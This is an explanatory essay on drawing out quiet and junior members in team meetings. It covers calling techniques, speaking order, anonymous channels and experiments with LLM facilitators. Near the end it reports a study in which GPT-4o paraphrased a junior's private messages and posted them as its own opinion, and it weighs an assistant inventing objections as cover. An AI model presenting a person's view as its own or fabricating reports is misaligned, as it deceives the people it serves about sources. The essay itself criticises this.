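Sending questions in advance is probably the most useful change for the developer, and it takes little effort. If the manager or the assistant circulates "Do you know of any fault that should delay Friday's release?" the day before, the developer can prepare two English sentences instead of planning them while listening. This also helps colleagues who prefer to think before they talk. It helps less if people stray from the agenda, because she will have prepared for the wrong discussion.

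If the developer can write her point, she doesn't have to compete for a turn to speak. *In Partnership with Cisco, UMN Computer Scientists Explore Video Conferencing Inequities*, from the University of Minnesota, reports that some non-native speakers and junior employees expressed themselves better in the chat, but that people had no shared expectations about it. If nobody reads the chat, the team will agree on Friday without seeing the developer's warning, unless the assistant reads it out.

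Longer pauses help when nobody could have sent a question in advance. If the assistant asked for five seconds of quiet before the team closed each of ten items, the pauses would take 50 seconds of a half-hour meeting, less than 3%. A quick colleague can still speak first when a pause ends, so a pause alone isn't enough. It works better if people use it to type, because several people can type at once.

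The assistant should offer these arrangements to all five members. If it offered them only to the developer, it would signal to the others that she needs help, and it would miss the tester if he is hard of hearing and has never mentioned it.

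## Calling on people and setting the speaking order

Questions sent in advance, a chat window and a few seconds of quiet make it easier for the developer to contribute, but she still has to do so unprompted. Elicitation means prompting a particular person to contribute, by calling on them, going round the table or asking them privately. These methods differ mainly in what they require of someone who would rather not speak.

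### Six ways to ask

In cold calling, the host asks a question and names somebody who hasn't volunteered. If the assistant did this to the developer, she would have to find both an answer and the English for it while four people waited. She could say "I don't know", but her manager would hear it. (Whether such a question is paternalistic depends on why the assistant asks it.)

In random calling, the assistant draws names at random. The developer no longer has to wonder why the assistant chose her, and the manager's name is as likely to come up as hers. But answering is just as hard as in cold calling, and anyone who dreads it has to dread every item, because their name could come up each time. Random calling can also miss people in a short meeting. If the assistant draws one of five names for each of ten items, a given member has about an 11% chance of never being called on.

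A host can soften either method by warning people beforehand, which some teachers call warm calling. The assistant might write to the developer, "I'd like to ask you about the phone tests in ten minutes. Would that be all right?" She can then prepare an answer or decline. If she is afraid of her manager, the warning only gives her longer to worry, unless she can decline without anyone knowing.

Going round the table gives everyone a turn in a set order, and anyone who doesn't want to speak need only say "pass". The others can hear who passes, so it helps if the manager sometimes passes too. Waiting for a turn also distracts people. In *The Next-in-Line Effect* (1973), Malcolm Brenner had people read words aloud in turn and found that they remembered little of what others had read just before them. The developer, rehearsing a sentence in her second language, could easily miss what the designer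 says before her.

The nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, combines writing with a round of the table. It gets its name because the members begin as a group in name only:

1. Silent writing. The host reads out a question, such as "What could go wrong if we release on Friday?", and everyone writes answers alone for several minutes.
2. Round-robin listing. Each person reads out one answer at a time while the host records it for all to see. Nobody comments yet. The rounds continue until the lists run out, and anyone can pass.
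3. Discussion. The group takes each item in turn, mainly to clarify it.
4. Private vote. Each person ranks the most important items on paper, and the host adds up the rankings.

The developer has to read "login fails on older phones" aloud, but reading from a list she has already written looks less like an attack on the manager's plan than an objection would. In an experiment Van de Ven and Delbecq published in 1974, groups using the technique produced nearly twice as many ideas as groups that simply talked. More ideas don't guarantee a better decision, and a full session can take over an hour. To choose a single release date, a team could write for two minutes and treat the vote as advice to the manager.

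In written brainstorming, people contribute ideas without speaking. In a version that Bernd Rohrbach published in 1968, six people each write three ideas on a sheet in five minutes, then pass it to a neighbor, who reads it and adds three more. After six rounds, they have up to 108 ideas. Reluctant speakers still have to write, but they don't have to compete for a turn. The method works better for collecting many options, such as ways to repair the login page, than for getting one person to report one fault.

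### What teachers have found

Most research on calling on people comes from college classrooms. In *Impact of Cold-Calling on Student Voluntary Participation* (2013), Dallimore, Hertenstein and Platt compared classes where instructors cold-called often with classes where they did so less. The study covered 16 sections of an accounting course with well over 600 students, according to Learning & the Brain's *Cold Calling and Bad Pizza*, so a typical section had about 40.

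More students volunteered answers in the classes with frequent cold calling, and the number who did grew during the course. Students in those classes also became more comfortable taking part in discussions, contrary to what many teachers fear, while comfort didn't change in the other classes.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), by the same three researchers, looked at men and women separately. More men and more women volunteered in classes with frequent cold calling. Women volunteered fewer answers than men where instructors seldom cold-called, but as many as men where instructors cold-called often.

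Nobody assigned these classes at random to frequent or infrequent cold calling, so The Learning Scientists' *Cold Calling and Classroom Discussions* warns that a teacher who starts cold calling may not see more participation or a smaller gap between men and women. Perhaps instructors who cold-call often are also better at leading discussions. Students may also volunteer more because they expect to be called on eventually and would rather answer an easy question than a hard one.

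Other studies found that students dislike being called on. Cooper, Downing and Brownell (2018), in *The influence of active learning practices on student anxiety*, interviewed 52 students from large biology courses at a university in the southwestern United States. Interviewers asked what made them more or less anxious in class, without suggesting any particular practice. Thirty-one said that cold or random calling made them more anxious, one said it had no effect, and 20 didn't bring it up. Nobody said it made them calmer. By contrast, group work and multiple-choice questions answered with a handheld device raised some students' anxiety and lowered others'.

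Cooper and colleagues traced the anxiety mainly to fear of negative evaluation, the dread of being judged badly by others. Some students kept thinking about it long afterwards. One spent up to a week going over what she had said to a classmate during group work, and avoided the classmate in case they brought it up.

Larger surveys suggest that speaking in front of everyone causes more anxiety than having no choice about it. In *How do undergraduates cope with anxiety resulting from active learning practices* (2020), students rated their anxiety from 1 to 7. Being called on by name averaged 4.82, volunteering an answer 4.04, and group work 2.65. In *Student anxiety in introductory biology classrooms* (2017), the gap was smaller, with cold calling at 3.68 and volunteering at 3.47. An assistant that waits for volunteers therefore spares people less anxiety than its designers might expect.

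### Why both findings can hold

Dallimore and colleagues tracked over a whole course how comfortable students said they were with taking part in discussions, while Cooper and colleagues asked what made students anxious. A student can hate being called on and still find that speaking becomes easier after it has happened several times. But unlike a patient in treatment for social anxiety, the student hasn't agreed to the practice.

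The classes differed as well. A mistake in front of 40 people who expect to take their turn is probably less embarrassing than one in a large lecture hall. Cooper and colleagues recruited students from two courses. Instructors in one never called on students who hadn't volunteered, and instructors in the other only sometimes did. Many students were describing experiences in other courses, and few may have had regular practice in a class where being called on without volunteering was normal.

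Averages can also hide the people who matter most here, those whom cold calling makes less comfortable. If 30 students in a section become a little more comfortable and 5 become much less so, the average may still rise. A company that tried cold calling in its meetings would miss such employees too if it looked only at the average rating.

### Why a meeting isn't a class

Learning & the Brain explains that Doug Lemov, a writer on teaching, recommends cold calling partly because it lets the teacher check what students have understood. Students expect such checks, since they came to learn and the teacher already knows the answer. In the software team, only the developer knows that the login page fails. If the assistant's question sounds like a test of whether she has been paying attention, it will make her defensive.

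A student who gives a wrong answer in class usually risks some embarrassment, and perhaps a few points. A developer can risk more by correctly saying "it isn't ready", because this may annoy the person who decides her pay. Practice can teach her that colleagues don't laugh at her English, but it can teach her that her manager welcomes bad news only if this is true. The classroom studies are therefore better evidence about shy employees than about those who fear their manager's reaction.

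A course also gives people many chances to practice over several months, and then it ends. If an assistant asked the developer three questions in one meeting, she would feel the discomfort without getting that much practice, and she would still have the same manager afterwards.

Some classroom advice does apply to AI assistants. Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Step 3* tells teachers to explain that they want more people to take part and aren't trying to trap anyone. It also suggests mixing questions to quiet students with contributions from talkative ones, and asking students how cold calling is affecting the discussion. An assistant that called only on the tester and the developer would ignore the advice about mixing, and everyone would soon realize how it chose people.

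### Who speaks first

A rule about speaking order applies to everyone, so the assistant doesn't have to decide who seems too quiet. One of the oldest examples is in the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law compiled around the year 200. In disputes about money or ritual purity, the most eminent judges gave their opinions first. In capital cases, the judges began from the side, where the least significant of them sat, according to the translation in *Mishnayos Sanhedrin Perek 4 Mishnah 2*.

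The usual explanation is that a junior judge who favored acquittal might not dare to contradict a senior one who had already argued for death. Other rules in the same chapter also protected the accused. For example, the court could acquit on the day of the trial but had to wait until the next day to convict. The rules evidently allowed senior judges to sway their juniors when only money was at stake, but guarded against this when a mistake could kill someone. A company could likewise reserve the junior-first order for decisions that are hard to reverse.

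When the justices of the US Supreme Court meet to discuss a case, the chief justice speaks first and the others follow in order of seniority, while the supreme courts of Canada and the United Kingdom begin with the most junior judge. The first speaker can influence the others by framing the case or sounding sure. In the American court, this is a stronger reason than fear to change the order, because justices can't lose their jobs for disagreeing with the chief justice.

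A small calculation shows what a group loses when its members follow the first speaker. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently and the majority decides, the group is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The group of three is right 78.4% of the time, more often than any of its members. If two members repeat whatever the first speaker says, the group is right only 70% of the time, the same as the first speaker alone.

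One follower is enough to cause this loss. If the second person copies the first, those two form a majority and the third person's opinion can't change the result. If each of the two later speakers has a 50% chance of copying the first, they both think for themselves only a quarter of the time. The group is then right $0.25 \times 78.4 + 0.75 \times 70 = 72.1$ percent of the time, which means it has lost three-quarters of the benefit of having three people.

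Changing the order helps only if people follow some speakers and not others. If the two juniors would copy their manager but not each other, and she copies nobody, then putting her last restores the full 78.4%. If everyone copies whoever speaks first, they will copy someone else when she goes last. The manager also has to keep her opinion to herself until her turn. If she opens the meeting with "We release on Friday unless something is badly broken", she has in effect spoken first, whatever order the assistant announces.

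The drawback of beginning with the most junior person, the developer, is that she would have to speak without knowing what anyone else thought and without time to plan while others talked. People who grew up believing that elders should speak first may also find it awkward, although a rule at least gives them permission to go before their elders. In a gentler version, the manager speaks last and the senior engineer, to whom the designer defers, speaks just before her. The other three go first, in any order.

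### Chatbots that invite quiet members

Researchers have recently tested chatbots that do some of this work in text discussions. The newest study, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), had 138 groups of three choose one of three candidates for a university job. Some facts about the candidates were known to all three members and others to only one, so no member could identify the best candidate alone. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. It resembles the release decision, where only the developer knows about the login fault.

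After each message, OpenAI's GPT-5 rated how useful three kinds of intervention would be: a summary, an invitation to a quiet member, or an argument against an emerging agreement. The assistant sent the highest-rated one if it scored above 70 out of 100. It wrote to everybody in some groups and to members privately in others. The remaining groups had no assistant. The assistant wasn't told which candidate was best.

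All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of the groups without the assistant and 56.5% of those with it, whether its messages were public or private. Groups that received public messages mentioned an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without the assistant. But the words were divided about as unequally among members with the assistant as without it.

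The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from inviting quiet members. Nearly everyone saw a summary, but only about a quarter of the people in the private version received an invitation. Success also required a unanimous choice. Groups with the assistant were much more likely to agree on somebody, so the assistant may have helped partly by getting them to reach a decision at all.

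Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested an assistant that relied more heavily on calling people by name. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event, and each member again held only some of the facts. Of 281 groups, 70 had GPT-4o as a facilitator, 70 had a human volunteer, 71 saw a single reminder to share what they knew, and 70 had no help. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds. It addressed someone directly in 68% of its messages, often with a line such as "Red, we haven't heard from you", while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs.

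Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 47% with a human facilitator and 39% without help. The best city was chosen by 23% of the groups with GPT-4o and 31% of those without help, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants liked the reminders to speak, but one felt pressured, as if the assistant had "singled me out". GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, about nine times as long as the human facilitators', and participants found GPT-4o more distracting.

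The two experiments may have ended differently because of what people believed at the start. In the city task, each person's own facts favored the same wrong city, so the group began in agreement and new facts had to change people's minds. In the hiring task, members' facts favored different candidates, and the assistant also argued against early agreement. If everyone but the developer already wants to release on Friday, her team's situation is closer to the city task. Getting her to mention the login fault may not be enough, because the others also have to change their minds.

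People's impressions are a poor guide to whether an assistant is including them. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three discussing how to divide real donations among charities. In the larger of its two studies, with 675 people, participants preferred having an AI facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. But turns were no more evenly distributed: the variance in members' numbers of turns was 2.22 without a facilitator and 2.39 and 2.14 with two versions of it. Members also took slightly fewer turns in total, and the facilitator shifted up to 5.5 percentage points of the money away from one charity. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion.

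Participants in the hiring study rated the public assistant more highly than the private one, and some disliked not knowing what the private one had told the others. The private assistant also sent each member separate summaries, and people have good reason to want everyone to see the same ones. That may be why these participants seem to disagree with the students who wanted Houtti's co-host to approach them privately. A 2022 experiment cited by Córdova and colleagues found that invitations to quiet members worked better in private. An assistant could post its summaries for everyone and send each invitation privately.

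The idea of an assistant that calls on people predates today's language models. In *Diplomat* (Hogan, 2021), a human moderator posed as software on Slack and addressed anyone who had been silent for eight messages or had written more than half of the messages in a run of at least eight. Because this includes heavy talkers, the assistant asks something of the manager as well as of quiet members.

None of these groups included a boss. The participants were mostly strangers who would never meet again, so they had little to lose by answering when the assistant called on them. The case of a robot that prompted junior doctors comes closer to the developer's situation.

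### Stanford's speaking queue

A platform at Stanford University has regulated turns in far more discussions than any of these experiments. It hosts online deliberative polls in video rooms, ideally with 8 to 15 people each, without a human moderator in each room. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, according to Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*.

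Microphones are off by default. Anyone who wants to talk clicks a button and joins a queue that everyone can see. The person at the front gets 45 seconds and may then rejoin at the end of the queue. For something urgent, such as a sound problem, a participant can interrupt for 15 seconds while the speaker's clock stops, but can't interrupt again immediately. A participant can also propose moving to the next topic, and everyone votes on it privately.

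With the queue, the developer would no longer be at a disadvantage for starting a fraction of a second late. She could click while the senior engineer was still talking and prepare her sentence while she waited. But if four people were ahead of her, she might wait three minutes, and the conversation could have moved on by then. The manager might also find the 45-second limit too short to explain the contract penalty, although she could rejoin the queue or ask for a longer limit.

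In early tests, Gelauff and colleagues also tried a queue that weighted people's places to make participation slightly more equal. Participants preferred the plain queue because they could see how it worked. If an assistant moves junior members up the line by a rule people can't see, they may suspect favoritism even if the adjustment is fair.

When someone hasn't spoken for about three minutes, the platform sends them a private message. It may read "We would like to hear what you think" or point to an argument the group has barely discussed. The software randomly withholds some of these messages so that researchers can measure their effect.

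Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, compared 27,899 messages with 5,222 that the software skipped, using data from 2022 to 2024. Within 30 seconds, 10.4% of the people who got a message asked to speak, compared with 6.4% of those whose message was skipped. This is a relative increase of about 65%, but only one extra request for every 25 messages. The first message to a person worked best and the effect had disappeared by the fourth, so an assistant gains little by repeating itself. GPT-4 rated the contributions that followed a message about as highly as those that followed a skipped one.

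About nine in ten messages got no response within those 30 seconds. This shows that people felt free to ignore the message, which few would feel if the assistant called on them aloud. Messaging people privately preserves that freedom but gets fewer of them to speak.

### Matching the technique to the silence

No single technique suits every reason for staying quiet.

| Why the person is quiet | What is likely to help | What is likely to go wrong |
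|---|---|---|
| Others start talking first | A speaking queue or a round of the table | An open "Any thoughts?", which the quickest person answers |
| Needs time to find the words | A warning beforehand or silent writing | Cold or random calling |
| Doubts that the point matters | One private prompt about a specific topic, or a round in which everyone lists a point | A public question that feels like a test |
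| Defers to senior colleagues | A rule that they speak last | A manager who gives her opinion in the agenda |
| Thinks the decision is already final | Asking before the manager has decided, and showing what could still change | Any technique used after the decision |
| Agrees or has nothing to add | A round with a right to pass | Repeated prompts |
| Is waiting to raise it privately, or is protesting | No prompt beyond the one everybody gets | Pressing for an explanation |
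| Fears punishment | Protection from the employer, or a way to raise the point without giving a name | Every technique that makes the person speak in front of the manager |

The assistant rarely knows which row applies, so it should choose a method that works for several rows and does little harm in the rest. For the Friday decision, it could send the question the day before, give everybody two minutes to write, and then go round the table, with the senior engineer fourth, the manager last and anyone allowed to pass. With 45 seconds each, this takes less than six minutes of the half-hour. It would help a developer who is slow to start, unsure of her English or doubtful that the login page matters. If she is afraid of her manager, she will probably pass, because she would still have to report the fault under her own name.

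## Anonymous contributions

A developer who is afraid to report the login fault under her own name could report it anonymously. Groups began trying this with computers in the 1980s, so there is plenty of research on what people do when they can't see who wrote a comment.

### Electronic meeting systems

An electronic meeting system was a set of networked computers, usually in one room, with software for running a discussion. The best known, GroupSystems, came from the University of Arizona. A human facilitator posted a question and everyone typed answers at once. The comments appeared on every screen without names. The group then sorted them into categories with the facilitator's help. Each member privately rated or ranked the options, and the software tallied the results.

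Typing in parallel and anonymity solve different problems. When five people share ten minutes of talk equally, each gets two minutes. When they type at the same time, each has the full ten, although they also need time to read. This would help a developer who is slow to start speaking in English, even if her name appeared beside her comments. Someone who fears the manager's reaction needs anonymity.

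Pinsonneault and Heppel (1997), in *Anonymity in Group Support Systems Research*, wrote that people hoped anonymity would reduce the fear of disapproval, make the evaluation of ideas more honest and improve decisions. They judged the evidence for these effects inconclusive.

### Does typing weaken rank?

According to the equalization hypothesis, high-status members dominate a group less when it communicates by computer than when it meets in person. Text leaves out the dress, manner and tone of voice that remind people of one another's status. Kiesler, Siegel and McGuire (1984) were early proponents of the hypothesis. It concerns the medium, so it should hold even when messages carry names.

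Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna (1991), in *The Equalization Phenomenon*, studied groups of one high-status and three low-status members, with each group making some decisions face to face and comparable ones by email. In person, the high-status member dominated the discussion, especially when their expertise was relevant, and was more often the first to argue for a particular choice. First advocates had more influence than later ones. By email, members took part more equally and low-status members were often the first to argue for a choice too, so influence was also more equal.

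Other researchers did not find this effect. In *Participation Equality and Influence* (1993), Weisband, Schneider and Connolly expected low-status members of three-person groups to participate more equally and have more influence online than in person, but the results did not support this. In *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information* (1995), they reported three experiments in which status differences persisted in person and online. They concluded that status labels, and the impressions people form from them, affect participation and influence more than the medium does.

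Moore's experiment supports this conclusion, since people's beliefs about which school their partner attended were enough to change how often they gave way. If the software team moved its discussion to a chat, the designer would no longer see the senior engineer frown, but would still see the engineer's name above his messages.

Tan, Wei and colleagues, in *Reducing Status Effects with Computer-Mediated Communication*, ran matching experiments in Singapore and the United States. They found that status had more influence when groups discussed a matter of preference than when they worked on a problem with a correct answer. The manager's rank is therefore likely to count for more when the group discusses whether a few locked-out customers justify a delay than when it discusses whether the login page works on older phones, which has a correct answer.

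### More criticism, but not clearly better decisions

Jessup, Connolly and Galegher (1990), in *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task*, found that anonymous group members commented more than named ones, were more critical and probing, and more often built on other people's ideas.

Connolly, Jessup and Valacich (1990), in *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups*, placed a confederate in each group, a member who secretly worked for them and typed either supportive or critical comments. Anonymous groups with a critical confederate produced the most original solutions and the most comments. Named groups with a supportive confederate produced the least, but were the most satisfied and thought themselves the most effective. The average quality of a solution was the same in all conditions.

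A company that wants a long list of possible faults might therefore accept a less pleasant session. But studies have not consistently found this gain in ideas. Tom Postmes and Martin Lea combined the results of nine experiments, which involved 264 groups and 1,101 people in total. According to the summary in *Identification of Comment Authorship in Anonymous Group Support Systems* (Hayne, Pollard and Rice, 2003), anonymity increased the number of remarks, especially critical ones, but had no overall effect on the number of ideas, the quality of decisions or people's satisfaction. Postmes and Lea suspected that opposite effects had cancelled out in the average, because anonymity can either weaken or strengthen a group's influence on its members.

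### How anonymity can strengthen group norms

The social psychologists Russell Spears and Martin Lea argued that anonymity can make people conform more rather than less. In their account, people sometimes think of themselves as individuals and sometimes as members of a group. When they can't tell the others apart, they notice individual differences less. If they already feel part of the group, they then think of themselves more as members and follow its norms more closely. If they don't, the group influences them less.

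In *De-individuation and Group Polarization in Computer-Mediated Communication* (1990), Spears, Lea and Stephen Lee had students discuss political topics by computer in groups of three. Some could see one another, and others sat in separate rooms. The researchers encouraged some students to think of themselves as group members and others as individuals. Students in separate rooms who thought of themselves as group members moved furthest toward the opinion they knew was typical of their group. Those in separate rooms who thought of themselves as individuals did not move toward it.

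The software team could have a similar problem, though writing unsigned comments isn't quite the same as being out of sight. Suppose its members are proud of never missing a deadline. If eight of ten unsigned comments favor Friday, they may read as the team's view and make a member with doubts feel disloyal. If the comments were signed, that member might notice that the senior engineer wrote five of the eight.

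The second part of the account is more favorable to anonymity. In *A Social Identity Model of Deindividuation Phenomena* (1995), Stephen Reicher, Spears and Postmes distinguished how people see themselves from what they dare to express in front of someone powerful. When the powerful person can't identify them, they can say things that person would otherwise punish. So anonymity may free the developer from her manager while tying her more closely to her colleagues. An assistant could limit the second effect by asking "What did you see in your own tests?", which addresses each member as an individual, rather than "Are we as a team ready?", which invites everyone to give the team's usual answer.

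### Working out who wrote it

All this assumes that the comments really are anonymous. In a small group they often aren't, because people know who is likely to hold which view.

Suppose a group consists of one junior and three seniors. In discussions of this kind, the junior posts an average of 0.6 dissenting comments and each senior posts 0.05, or one every twenty discussions. When an unsigned dissent appears, the chance that the junior wrote it is her share of the total:

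$$P(\text{junior}) = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 3 \times 0.05} = 0.8$$

The software has removed her name, but the seniors can still be 80% sure that she wrote the comment. Adding seniors lowers that probability slowly, and it would take twelve in total to bring it down to 50%. Adding a second junior who dissents as often as the first lowers it to 44%, which would otherwise take twelve additional seniors. A dissenter's protection depends on how many other people might plausibly have written the same thing.

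Writing style can also reveal who wrote a comment. Hayne, Pollard and Rice had run more than 200 electronic meetings and noticed that participants spent the breaks trying to work out who had said what. To test how well people do this, they studied 124 business students in 32 groups of three to five, who had worked together for about four months. Each group spent 45 minutes typing unsigned comments about privacy and ethics at work. Members then saw a selection of the comments and named who wrote each one, or left it blank if they weren't sure.

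People guessed correctly 60% of the time, compared with 35% by chance. Counting every blank as a mistake lowers the figure to 43%. Jokes were the easiest to recognize, with 68% of guesses correct. People said that "the way they write" and "grammar" had helped them guess. Those cues make it harder for the only member of the software team who writes in a second language to stay anonymous.

Hayne and colleagues asked students to guess and promised to recognize the best guessers in class, so the study doesn't show how often people guess unprompted. A manager who has just read an objection to her plan may have a stronger motive to guess than these students did. Larger groups offer better protection. Hayne and Rice (1997), in *Attribution accuracy when using anonymity in group support systems*, studied seven groups of 13 to 26 members who had worked together for years. They found that only about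 12% of guesses were right, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

Wrong guesses about who wrote a comment also do harm. If the manager decides that the tester wrote the developer's comment, the tester takes the blame for the objection and can't prove that someone else made it. A team may also reject a good point because it wrongly believes a newcomer made it.

The software itself can reveal who wrote a comment. GroupSystems kept no record of authors, but before shutting the program down, the researchers could determine which workstation had sent each comment. An assistant that receives private messages and stores them in the employer's account makes it much easier to identify who wrote them.

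### Hiding a person among machine-written objections

An assistant can also post objections of its own, so that readers no longer know whether a given one came from a person. If it adds 0.75 dissents per discussion to the example, the junior's share falls by half:

$$P(\text{junior}) = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.15 + 0.75} = 0.4$$

Half of the dissents now come from the machine. It would have to write 1.65 dissents per discussion, more than two-thirds of the total, to lower the probability that the junior wrote a given dissent to 25%, the chance of picking the junior at random from the four members. Even then, the junior would be twelve times as likely as any one senior to have written it, because the machine's dissents lower every member's share in the same proportion.

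The method also works only if the assistant's objections look like the human ones. A language model can easily ask whether anyone has tested older phones, but it can't see the login page fail on one. Specific reports like that are the most useful to the team and the hardest to disguise. Suppose every human dissent reports something specific and only one in fifteen of the assistant's does. The probability that the junior wrote a given specific objection is then 0.6/0.8, or 75%, so adding the assistant's objections hardly protects her.

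### The Korean experiment

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of disguise on people. The researchers recruited 96 Koreans, with an average age of 27, and formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", choosing the roles at random. Each group discussed in a text chat whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. Nobody knew the others' names, but each message carried the label Senior, Junior or AI Agent.

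The researchers gave the seniors some power by letting them decide whether the junior deserved a bonus, and told the junior about this. They also created a disagreement by instructing the seniors to favor stability and a proven record, and the junior to favor bold choices with visible results.

Every group made one decision without AI. For the other decision, half the groups had an assistant that posted counterarguments. After every eight messages, OpenAI's GPT-4o summarized the majority view, expressed some agreement and then gently questioned it. The other half had a version that also let the junior send it private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own opinion. If the junior had sent nothing, it wrote a counterargument as in the first version. The seniors didn't know about the private messages, because the researchers wanted to hide even the fact that somebody disagreed,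 which an ordinary suggestion box would have revealed.

The researchers expected the private channel to make juniors feel safer, but it made them feel less safe. The table shows juniors' average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| Junior's rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments mixed with the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized (lower is better) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
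| Overall satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Own influence on the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

The seniors' ratings hardly changed. Juniors with the private channel typed about 23% more than juniors without AI, but did not send more messages. The increase in typing was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so the paper's claim of higher participation is somewhat overstated.

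About 80% of the final decisions went the way the seniors preferred. Neither version of the assistant gave the junior much chance of winning.

Lee and colleagues explain the results by how the seniors perceived the messages. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When the group ignored a counterargument the AI had thought of, nobody felt slighted, and the junior was at least no longer the only one to disagree. But when the group ignored the AI's paraphrase of a junior's opinion, the junior knew that the opinion was their own. One junior had expected the opinion to get more recognition coming from the AI and felt intimidated when it didn't.

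There were practical annoyances too. Juniors had to follow the chat, decide what to tell the AI and then wait up to eight messages for it to speak, by which time the discussion might have moved on. One complained that the AI had phrased the idea too formally.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate it because messages sent through the private channel were unsigned, reworded, late and attributed to a machine. No group had a plain anonymous channel, in which the assistant would say that a member had raised a point. Several participants thought they would have paid more attention to a message from a person, so a plain channel might have worked better.

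Also, only 12 juniors used each version of the assistant, so a single junior answering 1 instead of 7 would lower an average by half a point. The researchers measured psychological safety with one question, about feeling comfortable expressing opinions in the group.

For anyone who wants to apply the result at work, the most important limitation is that the roles were assigned. Strangers played seniors and juniors for an afternoon and defended opinions that the researchers had given them. The juniors could lose a small bonus (in fact, everyone received the same pay) but not a promotion or a manager's goodwill. Anonymity is supposed to protect people from that kind of lasting harm, which was not possible here. The juniors felt the frustration of having their messages ignored but faced little of the danger that might make anonymity worthwhile. A developer who fears her manager might accept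 that frustration in exchange for protection.

These decisions also had no correct answer. Senior people who dismiss a chatbot's opinion about a promotion might still check a report that the login page fails on older phones, because anyone with such a phone can test it in a minute. The result is therefore stronger evidence against relaying opinions this way than against relaying facts.

### Honesty about who is speaking

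When the assistant posted a junior's view as its own, it misled the seniors, who gave the view the weight they thought a machine's opinion deserved. Some of them might have listened if they had known that a colleague held it. The deception therefore worked against both the seniors and the junior it was supposed to protect.

Before the experiment, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) described an earlier version of the system in *Amplifying Minority Voices*. They proposed that the AI should argue for the member's view as its own so that the member wouldn't have to confront anyone.

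An assistant can keep a contributor's name secret without misleading anyone. If it says "One member reports that login fails on older phones," everyone knows that it is withholding a name. Saying "I think login may fail on older phones" would give a false source. Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly allows Claude to decline to share information but says it should not deliberately create false impressions. It doesn't treat arguing an assigned side as lying, so an assistant that has announced it will challenge the majority may do so without holding the opinion. That exception doesn't cover presenting a colleague's sincere report as its own.

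The label "one member reports" may protect the developer too little. In the example with three seniors, it tells them that a person wrote the comment, which returns the probability to 80%. This is a serious argument for a small deception to protect her, but the deception works only while nobody knows about the private channel. The seniors in an experiment lasting under two hours had no way to find out about it. A manager whose company has bought the assistant can read its documentation or switch on the same feature herself. She then has reason to suspect that any objection from the assistant comes from someone on her team, even when it doesn't.

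The assistant could instead announce the arrangement at the start: "I will post objections during this meeting. Some will be mine and some will come from members, and I won't tell you which." Nobody would be misled, and readers would have a reason not to dismiss an objection merely because the assistant posted it. The arrangement is untested, and as with any disguise, specific reports would still stand out. The assistant couldn't honestly hide them among invented faults. A made-up report about the payment page would waste the tester's afternoon and make the team doubt the real one.

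The assistant should also represent the author honestly. If the developer writes that login fails on two phones and the assistant posts that there are "serious concerns about compatibility", it has misrepresented her and made the report harder to check. Lee and colleagues suggest letting senders preview, edit and approve the wording and choose when it appears. They also think such a channel may suit slower exchanges, such as collecting points before a meeting, better than live ones. The developer would then have time to correct the text, and if all five members had to send something, the existence of a message would reveal nothing about her.

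### The cost in credit and accountability

*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a related position paper, distinguishes anonymity from authenticity, which here roughly means that people can recognize a contribution as their own and have others acknowledge it. Speaking openly preserves authenticity but exposes the speaker. Full anonymity can remove that danger, but it can also remove the speaker's ownership of the contribution. A system can therefore lead juniors to write more without making them feel heard.

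A new employee benefits from getting credit for her ideas. If the developer's unsigned warning prevents a bad release, her manager won't know to credit her when deciding on promotions, and will still think of her as the person who speaks for one minute. (Making sure a named junior employee keeps credit for an idea is a different task for an assistant.) Repeated anonymity could keep her status low, because colleagues can't learn that she is often right.

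Anonymity also prevents the group from directly asking an author which phones failed, whether the fault happens every time or whether she has a stake in a delay. The assistant could pass such questions back to her, but each answer would give the others another clue to who she is. A team doesn't need the author if it can check the claim itself, but it does need her to judge a comment such as "the senior engineer's code is always late", which might be a fair warning or the product of a grudge.

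Senior people can abuse the channel too. Lee and colleagues warn that members of the majority could use anonymity to reinforce their dominance. The manager might send two unsigned comments in favor of Friday and then say that the team seems to agree. The assistant could at least stop her from looking like several people by limiting everyone to one unsigned comment per item.

Lastly, an organization can use a private channel as an excuse for not making it safe to speak openly. Lee and Lee argue that AI should prompt a group to reflect and should not replace the organization's responsibility for that safety. They add that the organizations that most need such a system may be the least likely to adopt it, or may adopt it in a form that serves the majority. If the company installs an anonymous channel but leaves managers free to punish whoever they think used it, the developer is right not to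 trust it.

Contributors can recover some of the credit they lose by commenting anonymously. When the assistant posts an unsigned comment, it could give the author a random code and store the code but not the name. If the release goes well and her manager is grateful for the warning, the developer can use the code to claim the comment. Otherwise, she can delete the code.

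## Amplifying junior members

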